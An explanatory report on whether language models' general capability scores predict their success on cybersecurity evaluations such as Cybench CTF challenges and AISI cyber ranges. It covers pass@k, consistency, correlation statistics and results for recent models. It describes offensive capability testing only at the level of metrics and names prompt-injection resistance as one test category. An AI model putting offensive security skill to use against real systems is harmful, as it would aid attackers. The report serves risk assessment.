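# Whether general capability predicts success on computer-security tasks

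## What do general capability and success on a security task mean, and how is each measured?

Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks cover mathematics, programming or general knowledge. Others cover computer security, where the model typically has to find and exploit a weakness in software. General capability is what a model's scores on many unrelated tests have in common, and researchers usually summarise it as one number. Models with a higher number also tend to do better on security tests. This matters because governments and AI developers use security tests to judge how much a model could help an attacker or a defender.

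Stronger models do better on security tasks in three ways: they solve more challenges, they solve the same challenge more consistently (in a larger share of repeated attempts), and they need fewer actions, where an action is one command or tool call.

These measures can rank models differently. For example, two invented models, A and B, each make ten attempts at each of 40 challenges. Model A solves 20 challenges every time and never solves the rest, while Model B solves every challenge in five of its ten attempts. Both succeed in half of their attempts, so their average scores are equal, even though B solves twice as many challenges and A is twice as consistent on the ones it can solve. The number of actions could rise or fall with ability. It may rise because a stronger model solves extra challenges by continuing to try where a weaker one gives up.

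### Capture-the-flag challenges

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the player receives a deliberately flawed program, file or website and must find a hidden string called the flag. Human teams compete for prizes by solving these challenges. CTF challenges suit automatic testing because the grader only has to check whether the submitted string matches the flag.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 such challenges from four competitions aimed at professionals: 17 from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert. The categories are cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous.

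In each attempt, the model gets a description of the goal and some starting files inside an isolated Linux machine. It writes a response containing one command, and the surrounding software runs the command and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches the limit on responses. A correct flag scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Zhang and colleagues also wrote intermediate questions for the challenges, which act as hints and let a model earn partial credit, but the public leaderboard's main figure is the "unguided" score, from attempts without them.

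The measure of difficulty was first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve a challenge during the competition. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. First solve time has a clear advantage over the points that organisers assign before a contest because it records how people actually performed. It also predicted the early results well. In 2024, 73% of the challenges with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes were solved by at least one of eight models. Without hints, none of the models solved a challenge with a longer first solve time.

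First solve time is still a rough measure. It records the fastest team's time in a field that ranged from about 500 teams to 4,493, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical expert would need. Times from different competitions are also hard to compare, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge about one HKCert challenge. Models have also long since passed the 2024 ceiling. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview essentially saturated Cybench, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them.

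### Cyber ranges

A CTF challenge usually isolates one skill. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent (a model that acts through tools) must complete a sequence of linked tasks, and failing one can block all the later ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs two ranges that appear often in the evidence, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". AISI measures the average number of milestones, or stages, that an agent completes. It calls each stage a "step", a word other researchers use for a single action.

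An average number of stages also doesn't show how often agents completed the whole attack. If agents complete half of a range on average, every attempt may have stalled in the middle, or half of the attempts may have completed the attack while the others failed at the start. A completion rate can't replace a stage average either. Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, but Epoch AI could not add that result to its collection of stage averages because AISI had not published the average. OpenAI uses a third method for its own 15 ranges, counting each as passed or failed with no credit for partial progress.

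### Attempts, harnesses, budgets and actions

The chance that one attempt succeeds is called pass@1. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is pass@k. If a model solves a certain challenge with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If *p* is 20%, pass@3 is 49% and pass@12 is 93%, so a model can have a high pass@12 and still fail four times out of five. Pass@12 is a reasonable measure for assessing the threat from a patient, well-funded attacker, but a poor one for studying consistency.

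Published security scores mix these measures. In Epoch AI's collection, AISI's CTF results are pass@1, OpenAI's are pass@12 (from 16 runs of each challenge), OpenAI's range results are pass@16, and Anthropic's test on blockchain contracts is pass@8. The choice can change a ranking. On Cybench in 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave each model one attempt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven challenges while GPT-4o solved five. When they counted the best of three attempts, both models solved seven.

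The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested the same two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with four harnesses, again counting the best of three attempts. Both models solved 17.5% of the challenges with the standard harness. With a harness that provided a fuller terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 20% and GPT-4o fell to 10%. That gap is only four challenges out of 40, so it is weak evidence, but it does mean that a security score describes a model and its harness together.

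A token budget caps how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write in one attempt. The main Cybench runs in 2024 allowed 15 responses per attempt and limited most models to 6,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. If those limits applied to each response, which seems the natural reading, an attempt could use at most 120,000 tokens. Most of the AISI range results that Epoch AI collected come from runs with a budget of 100 million tokens. A newer model's score on a newer test may therefore reflect a budget hundreds of times larger.

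Actions are hard to count consistently because researchers, who call them steps, turns or rounds, don't all count the same thing. Cybench allows one command per response, so the number of responses equals the number of actions. A harness that accepts several tool calls in one response would give a lower count of turns for identical work. Commands also vary in how much they do, since a model can write a short script that does the work of 20 separate commands. Limits distort the count as well. If an attempt stops at 15 responses without a flag, the model may have needed more responses, or it may never have found the flag.

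### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most developed single scale of general capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It allows comparisons between models from different years, most pairs of which have few tests in common because old benchmarks saturate and new ones are too hard for old models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) showed how to link the tests through the models that took more than one of them. The paper fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks.

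The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI value), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%.

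For example, suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 50%. A model with an ECI of 150 is 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, so the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Models at 160 and 170 should score 88% and 95%. The gain from each additional 10 points of ECI therefore shrinks from 23 percentage points to 15 and then to 7. If a security test is much too hard or too easy for a group of models, they will get similar scores even when their capabilities differ.

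Slopes vary a good deal. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty in Epoch AI's example. But a model needs about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The fitting procedure estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the grid of scores, some of which are missing. It uses no information about release dates or computing power. The capability and difficulty numbers are meaningful only relative to each other, because adding 10 points to every model and every benchmark would change no prediction, and neither would stretching the whole scale and flattening the slopes to match. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

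Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. When a model has several scores on a benchmark, for instance at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI keeps the highest, so an ECI value describes a model close to its best. Two of the benchmarks, Cybench and ExploitBench, are security tests. Some of the agreement between ECI and Cybench scores therefore arises because Cybench scores are used to calculate ECI. This effect should be small, since only two of the 59 benchmarks are security tests.

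Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate scale for security, the Cyber ECI, which draws on 34 additional security benchmarks. A model whose Cyber ECI exceeds its general ECI does better on security than its other scores would suggest. But Epoch AI scales the two to rise at the same overall pace, so comparing them can't show whether security ability as a whole is growing faster than general capability.

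Epoch AI writes that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 on its index should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions dictate these intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection seems right about the distances between scores, but it weakens the ranking of models much less. The distances also have some outside support. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with time horizons from the research organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon explained 85% of the variation. Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the index, so repeating the check today would be partly circular.

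### Why one number works, and what it loses

A single number can summarize general capability because models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. In Epoch AI's data, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. If mathematics and programming scores were unrelated, no value of *C* could predict both, and the formula would fit badly. Ho and colleagues found that it explained 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, which is a fairly good fit.

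Other methods also find a general factor, but they differ on how much of the variation between models it explains. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation. This sum captured about half, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. A factor analysis of 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributed 75% of the variation to one factor. Much of the difference is probably because that analysis used only ten popular benchmarks, while Epoch AI's covered a wider set and had to estimate many missing scores.

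A single capability number does not show each model's particular strengths. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully capture what models can do, and they chose it for simplicity. Their formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. The second component in Epoch AI's analysis reflects similar differences. It gives positive weight to tasks that involve operating software and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude. The component was only borderline significant. Still, security tasks involve a lot of coding and operating software, so two models with equal ECI values could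 plausibly differ on them in this way.

Epoch AI also offers two possible explanations for the shared dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work to raise all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI reads Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

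## How closely do general scores and security scores move together across models?

Across wide groups of models, scores on security tests tend to rise with general scores. In one study of more than 50 models, scores on a security knowledge quiz correlated with general capability about as closely as scores on a broad test of academic knowledge did. There is much less evidence about tasks in which a model has to act, such as CTF challenges and cyber ranges, and no published study seems to report how a general index correlates with recent scores on them across many models. The size of any correlation also depends heavily on which models are included.

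### Correlations between benchmarks

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It runs from −1, where one always falls as the other rises, through 0 to 1. Epoch AI uses rank correlation (also called Spearman correlation), which compares only the order of the models and ignores the gaps between them. This suits benchmarks, because equal gains in capability don't produce equal gains in score. For *n* models without ties, the formula is

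rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Suppose five models finish in the same order on two tests, except that the top two trade places. The sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. If the first and third trade places instead, it is 0.6.

The median correlation of 0.73 is for pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. Epoch AI sorted these benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different ones, so a mathematics test predicts the order of models on a coding test nearly as well as on another mathematics test. Epoch AI's description of its method swaps the two figures, but only this assignment fits its conclusion that correlations across categories are nearly as high as those within them.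 These figures make a close link between general and security scores plausible, but they don't measure it because security is not one of the four categories.

The ECI correlates even more strongly with the individual benchmarks (median 0.90, range 0.46 to 0.96), but it is calculated from those benchmarks' scores.

Only five models are shared. Of the 120 ways to order them, five give a correlation of 0.9 or more with any fixed order, so two unrelated tests would reach 0.9 by chance about 4% of the time. Epoch AI warns that its estimates rest on few observations, and it also warns about release dates. Benchmarks that span many years tend to correlate well with each other, whatever they measure, because almost any test would put models released that far apart in the same order. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers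 only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for disagreement.

### Security knowledge

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) give the clearest figures on security in *Safetywashing*, which examines whether popular tests of AI safety mostly measure general capability. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's results on 12 general benchmarks into a capability score, then calculated that score's rank correlation with each safety test across models. They did this separately for 27 base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions. The capability score accounted for 78% of the variation in the general benchmark results for base models and 71% for chat models.

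One of the safety tests was the cybersecurity part of WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice quiz on knowledge that could help an attacker. The share of questions a model answered correctly had a rank correlation with its general capability score of 0.88 for base models and 0.86 for chat models. Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative (−0.88 and −0.86) because they scored safety tests so that a higher number means a safer model, and a model that answers more WMDP questions correctly gets a lower safety score.

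These correlations are high compared with those between pairs of general benchmarks, which averaged 0.675 for chat models. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, is one of the 12 benchmarks used to calculate the chat models' capability score, and it correlated with that score at 0.83. The WMDP quiz correlated slightly more strongly with the score, although it wasn't one of the 12.

Ren and colleagues also used CyberSecEval 2, a collection of security tests with more varied aims. The results below keep the published signs.

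| Test | Score used | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | Accuracy, inverted | −0.88 | −0.86 |
| CyberSecEval 2: Exploit | Vulnerability detection rate | −0.38 | −0.50 |
| CyberSecEval 2: Instruct | Rate of safe suggestions | −0.49 | −0.86 |
| CyberSecEval 2: MITRE | Rate of safe responses | −0.20 | +0.40 |
| CyberSecEval 2: Prompt injection | Rate of failed attacks | −0.17 | −0.19 |
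| CyberSecEval 2: False refusals | Accuracy | −0.44 | −0.25 |

Most of the CyberSecEval 2 correlations are much weaker than those for the WMDP quiz. The exception is the Instruct test, where the correlation is as strong as WMDP's and the more capable chat models made safe suggestions less often.

I would not read the weaker correlations as evidence that security ability is separate from general capability, because most of these tests measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do.

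The MITRE test, for example, records whether a model responds safely to requests for help with attacks, and a model that refuses may still be able to help. The Exploit test comes closer to measuring skill, but it is unclear whether a higher score means more skill or less. Read literally, the label means that stronger models detected fewer vulnerabilities, which would be odd, but if the score is inverted, as WMDP's is, they detected more.

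Release date can't explain much of the WMDP result, because the models all came out within about a year, between mid-2023 and spring 2024. They differed mainly in size, from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 180 billion, and in the amount of computing power used to train them. Training compute alone correlated with quiz accuracy at 0.86 among the chat models. So security knowledge does seem to increase with scale, at least across a very wide range of sizes. But these models are old and weak by current standards, and answering a quiz is very different from breaking into a network.

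Newer quizzes do not separate the best models well. *CyberCertBench* (2026) compared 11 models on six tests of security knowledge. The leading models had perfect or near-perfect scores on the general IT security tests. On a specialised test about ISA/IEC 62443, a set of standards for industrial systems, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with 81%. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower, although it is stronger on most general tests. One reversal is weak evidence, but a correlation of 0.86 does leave room for exceptions.

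### Tasks that require action

Quiz results don't show whether general scores also predict how well a model performs tasks using tools. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested this outside security in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in these scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first component roughly reflects general capability, the second reasoning and the third programming.

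They then used these components to predict results on harder tasks:

log-odds of the error rate ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Here each *S* is a model's value on one component, and the β values and α are fitted to the data. Using log-odds turns a straight line into an S-shaped curve, much like the one behind the ECI. To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and predicted how GPT-4 would do on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two sets of agent tasks. They report that the predictions were precise.

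This is good evidence that simple tests can predict success on agent tasks, even for a model much more capable than those used to fit the forecast. It is weaker evidence that a single general score can do so, because the method used several components and programming ability drove agent performance. Neither collection is a security benchmark, though security tasks also involve a lot of programming.

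Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a much looser link in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six agent benchmarks, covering web browsing, finance, planning in a game, office work, software engineering, and command-line tasks, some of which involve security. They measured general capability with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and filled some gaps with their own estimates. The correlation between a model's index score and its average benchmark score as a single agent was only 0.45.

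With only nine models, that figure is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.31 to 0.86, which is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. The agent scores are also noisy, since two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration. At that size, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

The choice of index also matters. GPT-5 nano, a small model, scored 59 on the index, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55. Most of that gap comes from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition on which GPT-5 nano scored 79 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 37. Without AIME, both models would average about 57. This looks like the "Claudiness" pattern again, in which Claude models are better at operating software than at advanced mathematics. An index that weights competition mathematics heavily will underrate such models as agents.

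Even in this study, general capability had some predictive value. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to 260 combinations of model, benchmark and agent design, and found that higher index values were associated with better performance after controlling for the other factors (p = 0.008). The regression was less accurate for three newer models, whose index of 75 was above the range it was fitted to. On web browsing, its predictions for single agents were off by 14 percentage points on average and were generally too high.

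### Release date as an explanation

Newer models usually have higher general scores and higher security scores. This could produce a strong correlation even if, among models released at the same time, the two had nothing to do with each other. A partial correlation checks for this by estimating the link between two quantities with a third held fixed. Writing *G* for the general score, *S* for the security score and *D* for release date, the formula is

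r(GS, D fixed) = (r(GS) − r(GD) × r(SD)) / √((1 − r(GD)²) × (1 − r(SD)²))

If all three correlations are 0.9, the numerator is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 and the denominator is 0.19, so the partial correlation is 0.47. The general score then accounts for 81% of the variation in security scores across the full group (0.9 squared), but only 22% of the variation among models of the same date (0.47 squared).

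Small changes in the inputs make a large difference, as these invented cases show:

| General and security | General and date | Security and date | General and security, date fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Release date accounts for the entire correlation of 0.81 in the last row. It could in principle also account for all of Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73. Two benchmarks that each correlate with release date at 0.85 would correlate with each other at 0.72, even if they were unrelated among models of the same age.

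*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) found that release date explained more than 91% of the variation in general scores among frontier models, a correlation above 0.95. But the frontier included only models that no earlier model had beaten, so scores had to rise with date.

However, a drop in the partial correlation doesn't prove that the original link was spurious. In the third row, date affects security scores only through general capability, yet the correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.67 because models of the same date differ less from each other. Date also has no effect of its own on a model, but stands in for better training methods and more computing power, which explain much of the rise in general capability. The partial correlation is the right figure for choosing between two models released in the same month. The full correlation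 is more relevant for predicting how security scores will change as models improve over several years, provided the causes of progress stay similar.

There is also some direct evidence that general scores carry information beyond release date. Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models, fitted curves to the older ones and predicted the benchmark scores of the newer ones. The typical error (root mean square) was 14.6 percentage points when they predicted from release date and 10.2 points when they used training compute. It fell to 8.0 points with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and to 6.8 points with the first principal component of the benchmark scores, calculated without the target benchmark. General scores should not have halved the error if release date were the whole explanation, although none of the six target benchmarks tested security.

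### Why the correlation falls among similar models

Correlations also shrink when the models in a comparison have similar abilities. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation in a narrower group is

r(narrow) = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

where *r* is the correlation across all models and *u* is the narrow group's spread in general scores as a fraction of the full spread. With *r* at 0.9 and *u* at 0.3, the result is 0.27 / 0.51, or about 0.53.

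Suppose general scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, security scores have one of 20 points, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Each extra general point then predicts an increase of 1.8 security points, and individual models typically miss the best-fit line by 8.7 points. In a narrower group of models whose general scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the differences predicted by the same line have a standard deviation of only 5.4 points, while the misses are as large as before. General scores still predict each model's security score as accurately as they did in the full group, but they are much less useful for ranking the models because the misses are now larger than the predicted differences.

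A spread of 30% is realistic, since the seven most capable of the 26 chat models in Ren and colleagues' data had about 31% of the full group's spread. If the formula holds roughly for rank correlations, the WMDP correlation of 0.86 would fall to about 0.46 among those seven. This may be why general and security rankings often disagree among the newest models but match closely across several years of models.

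This effect overlaps with the effect of release date, because models released around the same time also tend to have similar abilities. Applying both corrections in full to the same data would therefore count some of the reduction twice. Saturation can lower the correlation further.

### What is missing for recent security tasks

Pimpale and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct test on agentic security tasks. They tested 17 models on Cybench with one simple harness, allowing up to 50 messages and two million tokens per attempt, and fitted an S-shaped curve from Elo ratings to Cybench scores. They then projected models' Elo ratings forward by date and used the curve to predict that the best models would solve 55% of the challenges in January 2026 with the simple harness, and 66% with the best harnesses in public use.

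Those forecasts now look low, since Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench by April 2026. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer. The forecasts could have been low because Elo ratings rose faster than expected or because Cybench scores rose faster than Elo. Elo is also a loose measure of general capability. In Ren and colleagues' study, the correlation between Chatbot Arena ratings and the capability score was only 0.62.

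Other recent datasets are too small or too narrow to show how closely general and security scores move together. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two cyber ranges. Even if the models' general and range scores correlated at 0.9, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.99. The models were also released over 18 months, from August 2024 to February 2026, so it would be hard to separate the effect of capability from that of release date. Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview plots its Cyber ECI against release date rather than general capability.

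Part of the problem is that few developers publish the necessary scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) looked for results on four benchmarks that test whether models can find or exploit vulnerabilities. It found scores only for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and none for the smaller or Indian models in its survey. A correlation calculated from published results like these would cover only a handful of the strongest models, where restriction of range is at its worst.

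Inconsistent testing would weaken the correlation further. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined how choices in the testing process affect scores and comparisons, using ten models and eight benchmarks that mostly test security knowledge and analysis. Even the set of questions can vary. SecBench, one of the eight, reportedly has 47,910 questions, but only 3,000 are public, and the study used the 661 of those that were multiple-choice and in English.

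Random error of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. If a general index had a reliability of 0.95 and a security test had one of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as about 0.73.

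## Do stronger models solve the same challenge more consistently?

A model can solve a challenge on one attempt and fail it on the next, so luck affects every score. Stronger models seem to depend less on luck. The clearest evidence comes from Cybench, where two Claude models each solved every challenge at least once and the stronger one succeeded in a larger share of its attempts. But the difference was small, and both models come from Anthropic. Most other published results don't show whether stronger models solve the same challenges more consistently or solve more challenges at least once.

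### Why an average hides consistency

Suppose a steady model always solves six of ten challenges and never solves the other four, while an erratic model solves each of the ten with probability 0.6. Both have a pass@1 of 60%, but pass@5 stays at 60% for the steady model and rises to 99% for the erratic one.

Pass@5 rewards the erratic model for its coverage. To reward consistency, researchers use the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, written pass^k. Here pass^5 is 60% for the steady model and only 8% for the erratic one (0.6^5). *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the security of AI agents, gives a way to estimate it. If *c* of *n* attempts at a challenge succeeded, then

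pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With six successes in ten attempts, pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. Averaging over all the challenges gives the figure for a whole benchmark.

The average score is a product of coverage and consistency:

pass@1 = coverage × average success rate on the challenges solved at least once

The steady model solves 60% of the challenges on every attempt and never solves the rest, while the erratic model solves every challenge in 60% of its attempts, so both have a pass@1 of 60%. A rise in pass@1 could therefore come from solving more challenges or from solving the same ones more consistently.

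A fair comparison of consistency also has to use the same challenges for both models. Averaging over only the challenges each model solves can make the stronger one look less consistent. Suppose a weak model solves ten challenges 90% of the time, and a stronger model solves those ten every time, plus ten harder ones 40% of the time. The stronger model averages 70% on the challenges it solves, compared with 90% for the weak model, even though it is better at every challenge.

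Greater consistency and wider coverage may also be the same improvement seen at different stages. The S-shaped curve that the ECI uses for benchmarks can also describe success on a single challenge. If a challenge has a slope of 0.1, models 10 points below, at and 10 points above its difficulty should succeed in 27%, 50% and 73% of attempts, so progress looks like growing consistency. If the slope is 0.5, the same models should succeed in 1%, 50% and 99% of attempts, so progress looks like new challenges being solved outright. A benchmark's overall slope isn't enough to tell which case applies, because mixing easy and hard challenges flattens the average curve even when each challenge has a steep one.

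### Cybench scores over time

Anthropic publishes Cybench results in its system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany its models. The scores below are all pass@1.

| System card | Challenges used | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 39 | 0.60 | 0.82 | | | |
| Opus 4.6 | 37 | 0.60 | 0.79 | | 0.93 | |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | | | 0.90 | 0.93 | |
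| Mythos Preview | 35 | | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The values for the three older models in the last row come from *Section 3*, an online summary with figures read off the card's chart.

The April card for Mythos Preview gives Opus 4.6 a score of 1.00. This must be pass@1, even though Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had a pass@1 of 0.93 and a pass@30 of 100%. The same chart shows 0.96 for Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic had already reported a pass@30 of 100% for that model, so the chart can't be showing pass@30. Mythos Preview also had only ten trials per challenge, too few to calculate pass@30.

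The same model, Opus 4.6, rose from a pass@1 of 0.93 in February to 1.00 in April because the test changed. Anthropic found grading errors that had marked correct submissions as wrong, and it also used two fewer challenges. In February, Opus 4.6 failed 7% of its attempts at 37 challenges, equivalent to failing about 2.6 challenges completely. It had solved each challenge at least once in 30 trials, so any two challenges could account for at most 1.9 of that 2.6. If April's 35 challenges were all among February's 37, better grading or new runs must explain the rest of the rise. A later edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, with changes up to 6 March, lists no correction to the Cybench score.

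Grading errors like these are a particular problem for measuring consistency. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct flags, a model that submits the correct flag every time will have a pass@1 of 95%. Its pass@30 will stay near 100%, because one accepted flag in 30 trials is enough. The grader's errors will therefore make the model look slightly inconsistent.

Scores from different cards are therefore poor evidence of a trend. Opus 4.5 went from 0.82 in Anthropic's original card to 0.79 and then 0.89, a 10-point spread. The order of models within a single card is more informative, because the challenges and grading are the same. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 both solved all 37 challenges at least once, so the gap between their scores of 0.90 and 0.93 is entirely a difference in consistency. Each model made 1,110 attempts, 30 per challenge, and the 3-point gap is about 2.5 times its standard error,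 so it is probably real for these challenges. Opus 4.6 also stayed ahead after the regrading, by 1.00 to 0.96.

Sonnet 4.6 is the newer of the two models, so release date can't explain this gap. Anthropic doesn't class it as a frontier model and reports that it performs slightly below Opus 4.6 on several tests of AI research skill. The comparison fits the idea that stronger models are more consistent, but one pair of closely related models can't establish a general rule.

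The two models also solved the same number of challenges in each category of Anthropic's wider security set, which includes the Cybench challenges: 13 of 13 in web security, 16 of 18 in cryptography, 5 of 7 in exploitation, 6 of 6 in reverse engineering and 5 of 5 in network attacks. These counts allowed 30 trials per challenge, and on their own they show no difference between the models.

Cybench can no longer show whether Mythos Preview is more consistent than Opus 4.6, since both score 1.00. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 of its attempts, so its average failure rate on these challenges is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The evidence about any single challenge is weaker, because a model with a 74% chance of solving a challenge would still solve it ten times in a row about once in 20.

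### AISI's challenge tiers

AISI's CTF suite has 95 tasks in four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports averages from five runs per model on the upper two tiers, with up to 50 million tokens per run. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 reached about 99% on practitioner tasks. The expert tier still separates the leading models:

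| Model | Average success, expert tier | Successes if there were 105 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 |

The last column is an inference. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105, the total number of runs if 21 tasks were run five times each.

If that is right, GPT-5.5's 75 successes could mean that it solved 15 tasks every time and never solved the other six. GPT-5.4's 55 could likewise mean that it solved 11 tasks every time and never solved the other ten. Both models would then be perfectly consistent, and the 19-point gap would come entirely from four extra tasks. But GPT-5.5 could also have solved all 21 tasks at least once and failed some attempts at each, and its average would be the same in either case. The totals for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7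 aren't multiples of five, so each model must have had mixed results on at least one task.

The statistical uncertainty in the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 depends on how consistently each model solves or fails the same task. If each model's 105 attempts were independent, the gap would be about 2.9 times its standard error. If each model always or never solves a given task, the repeat runs add no information, leaving 21 observations per model and a gap of about 1.3 standard errors, treating the two sets of results as separate samples. Comparing the models task by task would probably narrow the uncertainty, since both took the same tasks, but it requires task-level results.

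The Decoder notes that the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is within the margin of error. The gap is also smaller than an unexplained change in Mythos Preview's own score, which AISI had reported as 73% in April. At 73%, Mythos Preview would rank first.

AISI also estimates an "80%-reliability" time horizon for security tasks, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task. The word "reliability" is slightly misleading, because an 80% success rate on 16-minute tasks could mean that the model solves each task four times in five, or that it always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest. The difference matters a lot to a user who needs a particular task done.

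AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) accounts for variation both between tasks and between runs of the same task. To estimate the uncertainty in the time horizon, AISI redraws the tasks at random, then redraws the runs within each task, and repeats this 1,000 times. This handles repeated runs properly but doesn't give the success rate for each task.

### Completions of "The Last Ones"

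A cyber range is a single challenge, so the share of runs that complete it measures consistency directly, unaffected by changes in coverage. However, runs are expensive, and researchers do few of them.

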